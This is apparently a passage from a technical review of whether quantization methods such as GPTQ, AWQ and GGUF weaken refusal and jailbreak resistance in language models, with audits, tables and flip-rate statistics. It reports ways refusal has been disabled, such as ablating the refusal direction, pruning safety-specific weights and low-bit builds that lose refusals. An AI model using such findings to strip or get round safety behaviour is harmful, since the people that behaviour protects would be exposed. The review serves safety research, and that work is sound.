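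The difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless text doesn't determine how much energy harmless text has along a direction, either. If activations along the direction average 0 on harmless text and 10 on harmful requests, harmless text may have almost no energy there. If the averages are −5 and 5, the difference is the same, but harmless text has an energy of at least 25. GPTQ doesn't subtract the mean, so it would penalize errors along the direction much more heavily in the second case.

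The direct test is a short calculation. Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length one, and let d be the number of dimensions. The ratio

rᵀHr / (tr(H)/d)

compares the calibration energy along r with the average over all directions. Since a few very strong channels can dominate the average, researchers should also check what share of the other directions have less energy than r.

This ratio applies to layers that read the model's running state, where Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction. H must come from the running state as the layer receives it, after any rescaling. Layers that write to the running state have a different input space. Their relevant input direction is Wᵀr, because such a layer adds rᵀWx along r.

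A literature search found no published measurement of how much calibration energy lies along the refusal direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports a similar quantity, the length of the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the typical length of an activation. But it is computed on those prompts instead of calibration text, and it measures a difference, not an energy. Other work examines what happens to the direction after compression. For example, Kaya cites a finding by Chhabra and Khalili (2025) that the refusal direction survives 8-bit and AWQ quantization.

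Encyclopedia articles also lack the tokens on which Arditi and colleagues measured activations, which come between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply. A calibration set of harmless conversations would include these tokens and, even without harmful requests, might protect the layers' behavior on them much better than plain text does.

### Indirect evidence from activations

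A defense called AlphaSteer provides some indirect evidence that harmful requests excite directions that harmless ones barely use. It adds a correction to the model's activations to make the model refuse malicious prompts. According to *PatchBench* (2026), AlphaSteer computes the correction from the prompt's own activation, using only directions in which a sample of harmless prompts has no energy, so the correction vanishes on prompts like those in the sample. *AlphaSteer* (2025) tested the method on an 8-billion-weight Llama and a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and found that harmless activations changed little, while malicious ones moved toward refusal. The correction could not move malicious activations if they had no energy outside the harmless directions. But this doesn't show that the original models use those extra directions to refuse.

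In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that models process harmful and useful prompts through broadly the same representations. They collected activations on 5,000 math problems and on two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts, then measured how much the highest-energy directions for each set overlapped. The math problems and the harmful prompts shared far more of these directions than chance would predict, and in some cases they overlapped more with each other than the two harmful sets did.

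Both results can be true. If each set has 100 leading directions and 99 of them are shared, the overlap is 0.99, but the remaining direction could still control refusal. The overlap shows that the calibration set protects much of what a model does with a harmful request, such as parsing the sentence and recognizing its topic, so any unprotected part would have to be small.

Later research has partly confirmed the idea of a single refusal direction. *RAS* (2026) computed the direction from five sets of prompts and found the results strongly aligned. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) found a dominant direction that best predicts harmfulness, along with weaker ones that respond to the wording of particular jailbreaks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes the single direction and computes a separate one for each category of request that a model should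 decline. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), over-refusal spreads over more directions than refusal of harmful requests. Researchers would therefore need to measure the energy along several directions, because a calibration set could protect the dominant one and still miss a weaker one that helps the model resist a certain kind of jailbreak.

### How few weights are specific to safety

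In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for weights that matter to refusal but not to ordinary tasks. These made up less than 3% of the weights in Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from zero to over 90%, while the smaller model's average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. They similarly analyzed the directions in each layer's output and found that about 2.5% were specific to safety.

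For their main result on individual weights, Wei and colleagues estimated how much the model's loss (its prediction error on the sample) would change if a weight were zero. Their percentages don't measure how much safety training changed the weights or how much energy the weights' inputs have. A weight can have little effect on predictions for ordinary text because its input has little energy or because its output rarely affects the next word. Only the first would make GPTQ treat errors in that weight as unimportant.

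Refusal also depends on parts of the model that ordinary tasks use. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most to safety, including those shared with ordinary tasks, average accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing just the most safety-relevant of 4,096 output directions reduced it to 38%. Information about harmfulness is also widespread. In the 7-billion-weight model, more than half of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carried enough of it for a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Ordinary calibration text would protect much of what refusal shares with ordinary tasks, so unnoticed damage is most likely in the small part specific to safety.

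Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) report in *Addition by Subtraction* that newer models still depend on only a few safety neurons. They further trained four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to refuse without relying on the original safety neurons. Refusal then became much harder to disable by removing neurons or the refusal direction, and general ability was largely unchanged. The concentration of refusal in a few weights therefore results from current training methods and could differ between models.

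Harmful compliance may also depend on rarely used weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights were critical for writing harmful answers. Without these weights, models gave far fewer harmful answers even under strong jailbreaks and kept most of their general ability, but they also refused more harmless requests. The same method could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities. Ordinary text triggers harmful answers about as rarely as it triggers refusals, so damage to rarely used weights could make a model either less safe or safer.

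### What an edit of low-curvature directions removes

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues come closest to testing the premise directly in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They deleted the parts of a model's weights that matter least on average over ordinary text, then tested which abilities the model lost. They measured importance by curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change.

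To estimate the curvature, they used a method called K-FAC. Suppose a layer receives the activation a, and an error Δ in its weights changes its output by Δa. Let g be the gradient, which gives the change in the loss per unit of change in each output. The loss then changes by about g·Δa, and the curvature along Δ is the average of (g·Δa)². K-FAC approximates this average with two matrices, the average A of aaᵀ and the average G of ggᵀ:

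average of (g·Δa)² ≈ tr(GΔAΔᵀ)

A is the same second-moment matrix as H in GPTQ. If every output mattered equally and independently, G would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the formula would reduce to GPTQ's objective. Unlike GPTQ, K-FAC also estimates how much each output direction affects the model's predictions.

K-FAC treats activations and gradients as independent, which makes rare mechanisms look even less important. Suppose an input feature and the gradient along some output direction both have amplitude 10 on the same one token in a thousand and are zero otherwise. The true average of the squared product is 0.001 × 100 × 100 = 10. K-FAC instead multiplies the separate averages of the squares, 0.1 and 0.1, and gets 0.01. This estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000 because the feature and the gradient always occur together.

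Merullo and colleagues computed A and G from about 20 million tokens of training text for OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public training data. They divided each weight matrix into components. Each component links one input direction (an eigenvector of A) to one output direction (an eigenvector of G), and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. The edit keeps the highest-curvature components that together account for 60% of the total curvature and sets the rest to zero. They applied the edit to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers.

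They expected the edit to remove memorized passages. Changing the weights that store one passage greatly increases the loss on that passage, but different passages use different weights. When the loss is averaged over a large sample, it therefore has low curvature along the weight directions that store individual passages, and high curvature along those used by mechanisms that many texts share. To test this, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorized and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also used a separate set of historical quotations.

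| Test | Original accuracy | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Obscure and common facts (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Trivia questions | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
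| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |

Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, a noticeable increase but small compared with the almost complete loss of recitation. The math errors were often in the calculation alone. In one example, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Accuracy barely fell on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but it fell by 78% relative to the original model on the chief executives of companies.

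These results support the idea that a model can lose rarely used content while appearing mostly intact. They also show that rarity alone doesn't determine what is lost. Boolean expression puzzles are rare in ordinary text, but the model solved them slightly better after the edit. It presumably solves them with general mechanisms that it also uses for other text.

Even memorized text shares its directions with other text. At one layer, activations on memorized passages were 23% stronger than those on other text along the half of the directions with the lowest curvature, while activations on other text were 26% stronger along the tenth with the highest curvature. These differences were modest, but the difference in what the model lost was very large.

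Compression is also gentler than this edit, which removes low-curvature components completely, however large they are. In the earlier example of the channel that equals ±0.01, the edit could delete the weight of 1,000 and lose the behavior, whereas changing that weight by 1 would shift the output by only 0.01. Quantization changes weights by limited amounts, while pruning can remove them entirely but takes their size into account. Compression may therefore preserve most of the behavior that the edit shows to depend on low-curvature directions.

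Merullo and colleagues also tried an edit that uses no text and simply removes the smallest singular components of some weight matrices, which contribute least to the matrix itself. At nearly the same perplexity, it reduced recitation to 3.0% on training text and 17.5% on quotations. This weakens the link with activation statistics, because recitation is also fragile under an unweighted method. In a 1-billion-weight model, however, the K-FAC edit suppressed quotations better, to 28% compared with 40% for the unweighted edit.

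Merullo and colleagues did not test refusals or any other safety behavior. Refusal could resemble a rarely used fact, because ordinary text rarely triggers it. But it could also resemble Boolean reasoning, because models appear to refuse many kinds of harmful requests through much the same mechanism, parts of which may serve other purposes.

Measuring curvature on harmful prompts cannot establish whether rarely triggered behavior lies in rarely used directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) presents a theory in which alignment depends on a few directions with high curvature, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) estimates the curvature of refusal from harmful prompts paired with refusals. Both concern sensitivity on safety-related inputs, but a weight direction can be sharp on those inputs and flat on encyclopedia text. The argument that these methods erase safety behavior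 requires this combination. Researchers could test for it by computing curvature on both kinds of text for the same chat model, or by applying the K-FAC edit to that model and counting how many harmful requests it still refuses.

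## Refusal and jailbreak resistance in quantized models

Quantization changes each weight by a limited amount, so a model might keep refusing even if its refusals depend on rare directions. Audits that compare models with their quantized copies on harmful requests have had conflicting results. Kadadekar found 4-bit builds that seemed to have lost most of their refusals, but *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that 4-bit quantization left most models at least as safe as before.

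### Severe losses in AWQ and GPTQ builds

Kadadekar compared 51 builds of six open models from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The models have 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights, according to a more detailed account of the same builds, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026). Forty builds, including the baselines, use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. The number in a GGUF format's name is roughly its bits per weight. Q4_K_M, a common choice, uses about 4.85. The baselines are 16-bit for the four smaller models and 8-bit for the two largest. The other 11 builds use AWQ or GPTQ at about 4 bits.

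Each build received 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of blunt harmful instructions, and 120 jailbreak prompts. It also did several hundred ordinary tasks, such as summarizing and writing code. The main quality score was BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer.

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds met the definition of a hidden danger. Their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points, while BERTScore fell by less than 2 points or rose. The other four, all Qwen models, also refused less but lost quality. *Technical Report 142*, which analyzes the same data, reports that safety changed faster than quality in 37 of the 45 compressed builds.

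The falls of 12 to 68 points match Banterhearts' scores from a keyword detector, which searches for about 15 refusal phrases. The report also gives scores from a language model that judged the replies. The table shows both sets of scores for the four smaller models, with changes in percentage points.

| Build | BERTScore | Refusal, by keywords | Refusal, by model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
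| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AWQ | −13.7 | −24.5 | −16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GPTQ | −13.0 | −47.7 | −29.5 |

Refusal losses were large when measured by the judge, but in most of these builds they were smaller than when measured by the keyword detector, because some builds had started to refuse in unusual words that the detector missed. Phi-2 under GPTQ, for example, refused 3.2% of requests according to the detector and 41.9% according to the judge.

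Kadadekar contrasts the AWQ and GPTQ builds with the six Q4_K_M builds, where the judge's refusal scores changed by less than 3 points. When refusals were counted by keywords, however, Llama 3.2 3B lost 10 points in Q4_K_M. Comparing the judge's figure for Q4_K_M with the keyword figures for AWQ and GPTQ therefore exaggerates the difference. The difference is still large for the four smaller models on the judge's scores alone, which changed by less than 3 points in Q4_K_M and by 16 to 44 points in AWQ and GPTQ.

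This contrast seems to support the argument from rare directions, since AWQ and GPTQ use calibration text and Q4_K_M can do without it. But AWQ did nearly as much damage to the Llama models as GPTQ, even though it can't trade errors between individual weights as GPTQ does. The difference in software may also explain the contrast. Banterhearts ran the GGUF builds, including the baselines, in Ollama, and ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds in the Transformers programming library. Ollama normally wraps each request in the markers that a chat model expects around a user's message, while in Transformers the experimenter's own code has to add them. Without these markers, a chat model may treat a request as text to continue and therefore refuse less often.

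The quality scores suggest that something other than rounding changed. For Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording with a reference answer, rose by 27 points. Banterhearts attributes such gains to fluent answers to harmful requests, which replaced short refusals. But the quality tasks Kadadekar lists are ordinary ones, so lost refusals should barely affect their scores. Rounding weights to 4 bits is also unlikely to make a small model so much better at these tasks. A difference in software or prompt format is a more plausible cause, and it could have lowered refusal as well. Running the uncompressed models in Transformers on the same prompts would show whether it did.

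The judging has a similar weakness. Banterhearts' account implies that a Qwen model judged the original Llama models' replies and Gemma 3 12B judged those of their AWQ and GPTQ builds. A third model, Claude Sonnet 4, later relabeled 11,470 replies from across the study and agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them. Kadadekar reports that no hidden-danger build changed category. The choice of judge is therefore unlikely to explain the collapse in the AWQ and GPTQ builds. It matters more for the three GGUF builds on the list, one of which was only a near case. They lost about 4, 4 and 8 points of refusal by the judge's scores, less than the 10 points the definition requires.

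Kadadekar also looked for a cause inside the models. In each layer examined, he classified as safety-associated the 5% of neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, a difference far too large to be chance. But the ratio was about the same in builds that failed and builds that didn't, so it could not predict which builds would lose refusals. Neither could the refusal direction, which stayed almost unchanged in every build, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original.

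The ratio of 1.39 is consistent with quantization doing more damage to the parts of a model that handle harmful requests, but it is weak evidence that covariance weighting is the cause. Neurons whose activations differ greatly between two kinds of prompts tend to have large activations, and large activations usually come with large absolute errors. The comparison also lacks an unweighted build in the same format, which could show whether the ratio is specific to AWQ and GPTQ.

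### Small or mixed effects in other audits

Prasad and Pal tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. A panel of six language models judged about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest damage was in SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model at 16 bits, where the attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. AWQ was also one of the two methods that did badly in Kadadekar's study, so the method alone doesn't determine the outcome.

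*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. AWQ and QUIK round weights individually, but QUIK leaves some important ones unquantized. QUIP# and AQLM round groups of weights jointly, which helps at very low bit widths. The researchers built a harder safety test, OpenSafetyMini, from 1,067 English questions in an older one, XSafety. They kept questions that GPT-4o estimated a model would probably decline for ethical reasons, then removed low-quality ones by hand. A Gemma model judged whether each reply was safe and agreed with human experts in 92% of cases.

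They also used SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test on topics such as ethics, health and privacy, which measures what a model knows about safety rather than whether it refuses. Removing Llama's refusal direction left its SafetyBench score unchanged at 73.9% but reduced its share of safe replies on OpenSafetyMini from 93.1% to 63.3%. SafetyBench can therefore serve as a rough measure of ability to compare with the change in behavior. The changes below are in percentage points.

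| Method and bits | Llama 3.1 8B, safe replies | Llama 3.1 8B, SafetyBench | Mistral 7B, safe replies | Mistral 7B, SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4 | −3.6 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +0.1 |
| QUIK, 4 | +0.2 | +0.7 | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| QUIP#, 4 | −8.6 | −10.6 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| QUIP#, 2 | −8.8 | −19.2 | −14.7 | −8.1 |
| AQLM, 2 | −4.0 | −14.1 | −6.9 | −2.8 |

The safety ranking of the methods depends on the model. At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Kaya describes a larger version of the study, with 66 quantized variants, which also found that no method was consistently the safest.

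The table gives mixed support to the claim that safety falls more than ability. In Mistral, the share of safe replies fell more than the SafetyBench score with every method. In Llama, the SafetyBench score fell more in the three most damaged builds. Small differences between the columns mean little, but a drop of 14 points in accuracy and only 4 points in safe replies is hard to describe as selective damage to safety.

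The best evidence on very small models comes from Abbas, Zia and Windridge's *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026). They sent all 520 AdvBench requests to eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. Two people labeled 100 replies, and the researchers used these labels to correct the automatic scores for the rest. At 4 bits, the refusal rate fell from 63.6% to 60.0%, and the harmful compliance rate rose from 28.0% to 30.6%.

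Results varied widely around these averages. Using an improved keyword detector, Abbas and colleagues found significantly fewer refusals in four of the eight models, with losses of 4.0 to 18.5 points, and significantly more in none. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, also fell significantly in only one of the four. So some small models lose refusals while keeping most of their knowledge. But the 4-bit format in this study, NF4, uses no calibration set, so covariance weighting cannot be the cause.

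Over-refusal on the 250 safe prompts of XSTest barely changed on average at 4 bits, going from 18.6% to 19.1%. But it rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The 0.5B model refused harmful requests about as often as before, so it had become worse at telling them apart from safe ones.

### Why the audits disagree

The audits disagree even about some of the models they share. By Kadadekar's keyword count, refusal in Llama 3.2 1B fell 62 points under AWQ, but Abbas and colleagues found a change of only 0.4 points in the same model under a different format, NF4. Results for Llama 3.2 3B differ even when the method is the same. Judged refusal fell about 22 points in both Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, whereas Kaya's AWQ build complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original and the GPTQ build complied 5 points less often. Kaya used different prompts,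 different software and smaller groups of weights for each rounding scale. Any of these could matter, and varying only the format cannot separate their effects.

Some quantized builds are broken. The perplexity of Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5 3B on ordinary text rose by a factor of about 11,000, while an AWQ build of the same model was fine. Kaya excluded the broken build. A keyword detector would probably have counted its output as a loss of refusal, because gibberish rarely contains refusal phrases, while a judge scoring replies for harmful help would probably have counted it as safe.

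Keyword detectors also fail on working models. Abbas and colleagues first used a common type of detector that searches the first 200 characters of a reply for 30 phrases. On their labeled AdvBench replies, which included many known problem cases, it found only a third of the refusals. It missed refusals from one model family that wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the phrase list didn't contain, and refusals that came after a long preamble.

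A refusal detector can report a loss that did not happen if it misses a larger share of refusals after quantization than before. If it misses the same share, it only makes a real change look smaller. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests both before and after quantization. If the detector recognizes 90% of the original model's refusals but only 60% of the quantized model's, which are phrased differently, the measured refusal rate falls 24 points, from 72% to 48%. Abbas and colleagues found some of this error in practice. Their improved detector recorded a loss of 4.7 points at 4 bits, of which 1.1 points were replies that people would still call refusals, 1.0 points were replies that neither refused nor gave harmful help, and 2.6 points were new harmful compliance.

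Those estimates assume that, among replies with the same automatic labels, people would call the same share harmful at 16 bits and at 4 bits. A share 2.6 points lower at 4 bits would eliminate the estimated rise in harmful compliance, and a share 2.6 points higher would double it. The labeled sample is too small to rule out either case. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because a separate classifier, WildGuard, agreed with the improved detector on the direction for all eight models.

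Differences between models may come from how firmly each one decides. Suppose a model's score for refusing a request, minus its score for complying, is the margin m, so the model refuses if m is positive. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small model that picks one of several options, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that quantization changes margins in a roughly linear way:

m′ ≈ c·m + b

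where c is usually below one. This rule predicted how many decisions would flip in 16 language models. Kaya adds that the effect differed between kinds of decision.

Shrinking a margin never changes its sign, so under this rule only the offset b can flip a decision. If c = 0.9 and b = −0.3, a weak refusal's margin falls from 0.2 to −0.12, and the model complies. A firm refusal's margin falls from 5 to 4.2, and the model still refuses. If b = +0.3 instead, the margin of a request the model narrowly answered rises from −0.2 to 0.12, and the model now refuses it. The same amount of quantization could therefore make one model less safe and another more cautious, and in both cases only the close decisions would change.

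*Sirius-Tiamat* found a different pattern in its small model, a downward shift with growing noise and no shrinkage toward zero, but the flips also occurred mainly at small margins. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that low-bit quantization affects some inputs far more than others. Small margins would explain why Prasad and Pal saw the most damage in the model that started out weakest.

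They would also explain why the choice of prompts matters. Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 99.8% of the AdvBench requests at 16 bits, but refusing such blunt requests is weak evidence of how a model handles subtler ones. Kharinaev and colleagues found that AWQ lowered Llama's rate of safe replies by only 0.6 points on XSafety, but by 3.6 points on the harder OpenSafetyMini. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which included tests in Korean and Arabic, reports that quantization consistently degraded safety, especially in languages other than English. An English calibration set underrepresents less common languages. But the models may also have become worse at those languages in general, in which case the loss would not be specific to safety.

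Decoding settings, which control how a model picks its words, can hide or magnify a change. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B's decisions on harmful requests rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at a temperature of 1. Prasad and Pal found that higher temperatures made decisions much less stable in vulnerable models, even when the average attack success rate changed little. Temperature and quantization mostly did not amplify each other's effects.

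The number of attempts matters even more. *Q-resafe* (2025) generates 49 replies to each request under different settings. If an audit counted a request as a success whenever the model complied in any of 49 independent replies, a model that complies 2% of the time would have an attack success rate of 63%, and one that complies 3% of the time would have a rate of 78%. With one reply per request, the same change would be one point instead of 15, and the model would appear almost unaffected.

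### Bit width and model size

Most 8-bit builds behave much like their originals. In Kadadekar's study, the judged refusal rate of 8-bit GGUF builds changed by at most 2.6 points. Abbas and colleagues found that average refusal rose slightly at 8 bits, from 63.6% to 64.8%, though one model, SmolLM2 1.7B, refused about 10 points more often. The 8-bit format in their study also rounds activations, which makes individual replies sensitive to trivial details. Changing only the order in which SmolLM2 1.7B processed the 520 requests switched 35 replies between refusal and non-refusal, but the overall refusal rate hardly changed.

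At 2 bits, general damage to the model makes safety results harder to interpret. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues distinguish two ways quantization fails. In one, the model's computations keep their normal pattern but lose precision, and in the other, the computation itself breaks down. They link this distinction to the steep drop in performance that usually occurs between 4 and 2 bits. Using human labels, Kharinaev and colleagues found that 2-bit QUIP# raised Llama's share of unsafe replies from 7.4% to 13.5%, but also raised its share of gibberish or repetitive replies from 0.7% to 6.3%.

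Bit width alone doesn't explain the refusal rates. According to the judge in Banterhearts' report, the GGUF build of Llama 3.2 1B still refused 97.7% of requests at about 2.5 bits, while the 4-bit GPTQ build refused 55.7%. The judge may have inflated the 2.5-bit build's rate by counting garbled text as refusals. Still, it would be surprising if GPTQ did so much more harm with considerably more bits, which is another reason to suspect the difference in software.

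Larger models seem to lose less, although the evidence covers only fairly small models. When scored by keywords, Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds lost 62 to 68 points in the 1-billion-weight Llama, 21 to 23 points in the 3-billion-weight Llama, and 12 to 19 points in the two models with more than 7 billion weights. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found the same trend in reward models, which score replies during training. Plain 4-bit rounding reversed 12.3% of the smallest model's preferences between two replies, 6.2% at 1.7 billion weights, 2.3% at 4 billion and 1.6% at 8 billion. Accuracy changed by less than one point in the two largest models. These preferences cover much more than safety.

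Size is not the only factor, however. Abbas and colleagues measured the largest loss in their largest model, SmolLM2 1.7B, while Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B barely changed. How a developer trained a model to refuse may matter more than a difference of a few hundred million weights.

*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* offers related evidence for models well above 8 billion weights, testing 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion. It quantizes the KV cache, the stored results from earlier tokens that a model reuses, and leaves the weights unchanged. At low bit widths, refusals dropped suddenly, and perplexity did little to predict the drop. Mistral 7B, for instance, lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

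A quantizer that uses one step size for a whole table of numbers has to make the step large enough for the largest channels, so smaller values lose most of their detail. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* proposes that the damage to refusal depends on whether the channels that carry it overlap with these unusually large ones. This explanation concerns the rounding scale and has little to do with rare directions, so it would apply even if the quantizer used no calibration text.

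### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

The models discussed in detail so far are dense, meaning every token passes through all of a layer's weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. If harmful requests use experts that ordinary text rarely reaches, few calibration tokens will reach those experts.

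Suppose a calibration set has 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, about 262,000 in total, and each token goes to 8 of 128 experts. If the experts were used evenly, each would receive about 16,000 tokens. An expert that the router selects for only one token in 10,000 would receive about 26. If its activations have 2,048 dimensions, those tokens span at most 26 of them, and H contains no information about the rest.

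This resembles the argument from rare directions, but the consequences differ. GPTQ treats each expert's weight matrices as separate layers, each with its own H, so it can't reduce the error in a frequently used expert by increasing the error in a rarely used one. Within the rarely used expert, damping gives the unseen directions a small, equal penalty, so GPTQ treats them much as round-to-nearest would. Even if GPTQ made the errors along the 26 directions seen in calibration a hundred times smaller, the errors along the others would grow by only about 6% on geometric average.

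An expert that receives few calibration tokens would thus benefit little from calibration. This might do little harm at 4 bits but a lot at 3 bits, where plain rounding ruined OPT-175B. Whether it affects refusal depends on which experts process harmful requests. Researchers can test this by counting the calibration tokens that reach each expert and checking whether the router sends harmful requests to the experts with the fewest.

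Abbas and colleagues capped replies at 64 tokens, and Banterhearts capped them at 256. A reasoning model might not reach its answer within those limits, because it writes out a long chain of thought first. A longer reply gives a small early error more room to grow, but it also gives the model more chances to detect that a request is harmful. An audit of reasoning models therefore needs to let them finish and judge the final answer, and it should separately check whether the reasoning contains harmful instructions.

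## Whether the weighting causes the loss

If covariance weighting makes models lose refusals, GPTQ should reduce refusals more than round-to-nearest does at the same number of bits, because round-to-nearest uses no activation statistics. If any weight error of similar size has the same effect, the two methods should reduce refusals about equally. Kaya comes closest to testing this, using three small chat models (Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B).

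### Two shifts from round-to-nearest

Kaya quantized each model to 4 bits with round-to-nearest, using one scale per group of 64 weights, and compared its replies with those of the 16-bit original in two settings. In the forced start, the model received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already filled in from a copy of the same model without its refusal direction. In the free start, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself. The model always chose the most probable next token, and replies stopped after 128 tokens. A larger Qwen model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

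At 4 bits, two models changed significantly, in opposite directions. In the forced start, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. In the free start, Llama's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Neither model changed significantly in the other setting, and Qwen3 4B did not change significantly in either.

Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had become more likely to refuse prompts in that style in general, not better at recognizing harm.

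The size of Qwen2.5's shift is uncertain. Kaya labeled 800 forced-start replies by hand, without seeing which build had written them, and found a shift of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Many replies reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply. Kaya counted these as harmful, while the judge usually did not. The shift is in the same direction under both sets of labels.

Since round-to-nearest produced both shifts, refusal can change without any covariance weighting. The weighting could still make the changes larger.

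### Changed replies without a changed rate

Kaya used 8-bit builds, which predicted text practically as well as the originals, to measure how much the labels change when quantization has almost no effect. In the forced start, only 8% of Qwen2.5's replies, 35% of Llama's and 7% of Qwen3's matched the original's token for token. The judge's label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests, in the same order. The rate of harmful replies changed by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, which chance could explain. Abbas and colleagues likewise found no significant change in over-refusal in any of their 8-bit builds.

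Labels can change this often because a tiny error may replace one early token, and the rest of the reply then follows from the new token. Such flips can go either way. If b prompts flip from refusal to compliance and c flip from compliance to refusal, out of n prompts in total, then

share of changed labels = (b + c)/n, and shift = (b − c)/n

In Llama's 4-bit build, for example, 104 of 562 labels changed in the forced start, 52 in each direction, so the shift was zero. In the free start, 67 of 400 labels changed, 54 toward refusal and 13 toward compliance. Kaya therefore tested each shift by calculating the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if both directions were equally likely. For the 54 to 13 split, that probability is less than one in a million.

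Counting only the lost refusals is also misleading. The original Llama gave no harmful reply to 390 of the forced-start requests, and the 4-bit build gave harmful replies to 52 of those. That count alone would suggest that quantization had destroyed 13% of the model's refusals, but the model gained just as many on other requests.

Quantization mostly flips replies that were close decisions for the original model. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized builds of ten models, made with methods including round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ. Up to 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased with no significant change in the overall bias score. Replies the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, and 4-bit builds changed 4 to 6 times as many replies as 8-bit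 builds.

*The Vulnerability Window* gives a formula for this pattern. If quantization adds random noise of typical size σ to a decision's margin m, the probability of a flip is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of σ flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 2σ flips 2.3% of the time. In the reward models tested, at least 88.9% of flips fell below 2σ in every setting. The formula works less well for chat models that act as judges. For one of them it predicted flips in 23.6% of decisions, and 37.6% flipped.

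A count of flips depends heavily on how many close decisions the test contains, so it cannot show that refusal has eroded. In one of the two models in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), 86% to 100% of each build's flips came from the 16.3% of questions on which the original gave its top answer a probability below 0.7. But one 4-bit build also flipped 11 of 18,125 decisions on which the original was at least 90% confident.

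### The size and the pattern of the error

Kaya then used matched perturbations to test whether the size of the rounding error explains the two shifts. Adding the real error to the 16-bit weights changed compliance with harmful requests by +4.8 and −10.7 points, close to the shifts in the real quantized builds, which confirms that the method works. The table shows the shifts for the other builds.

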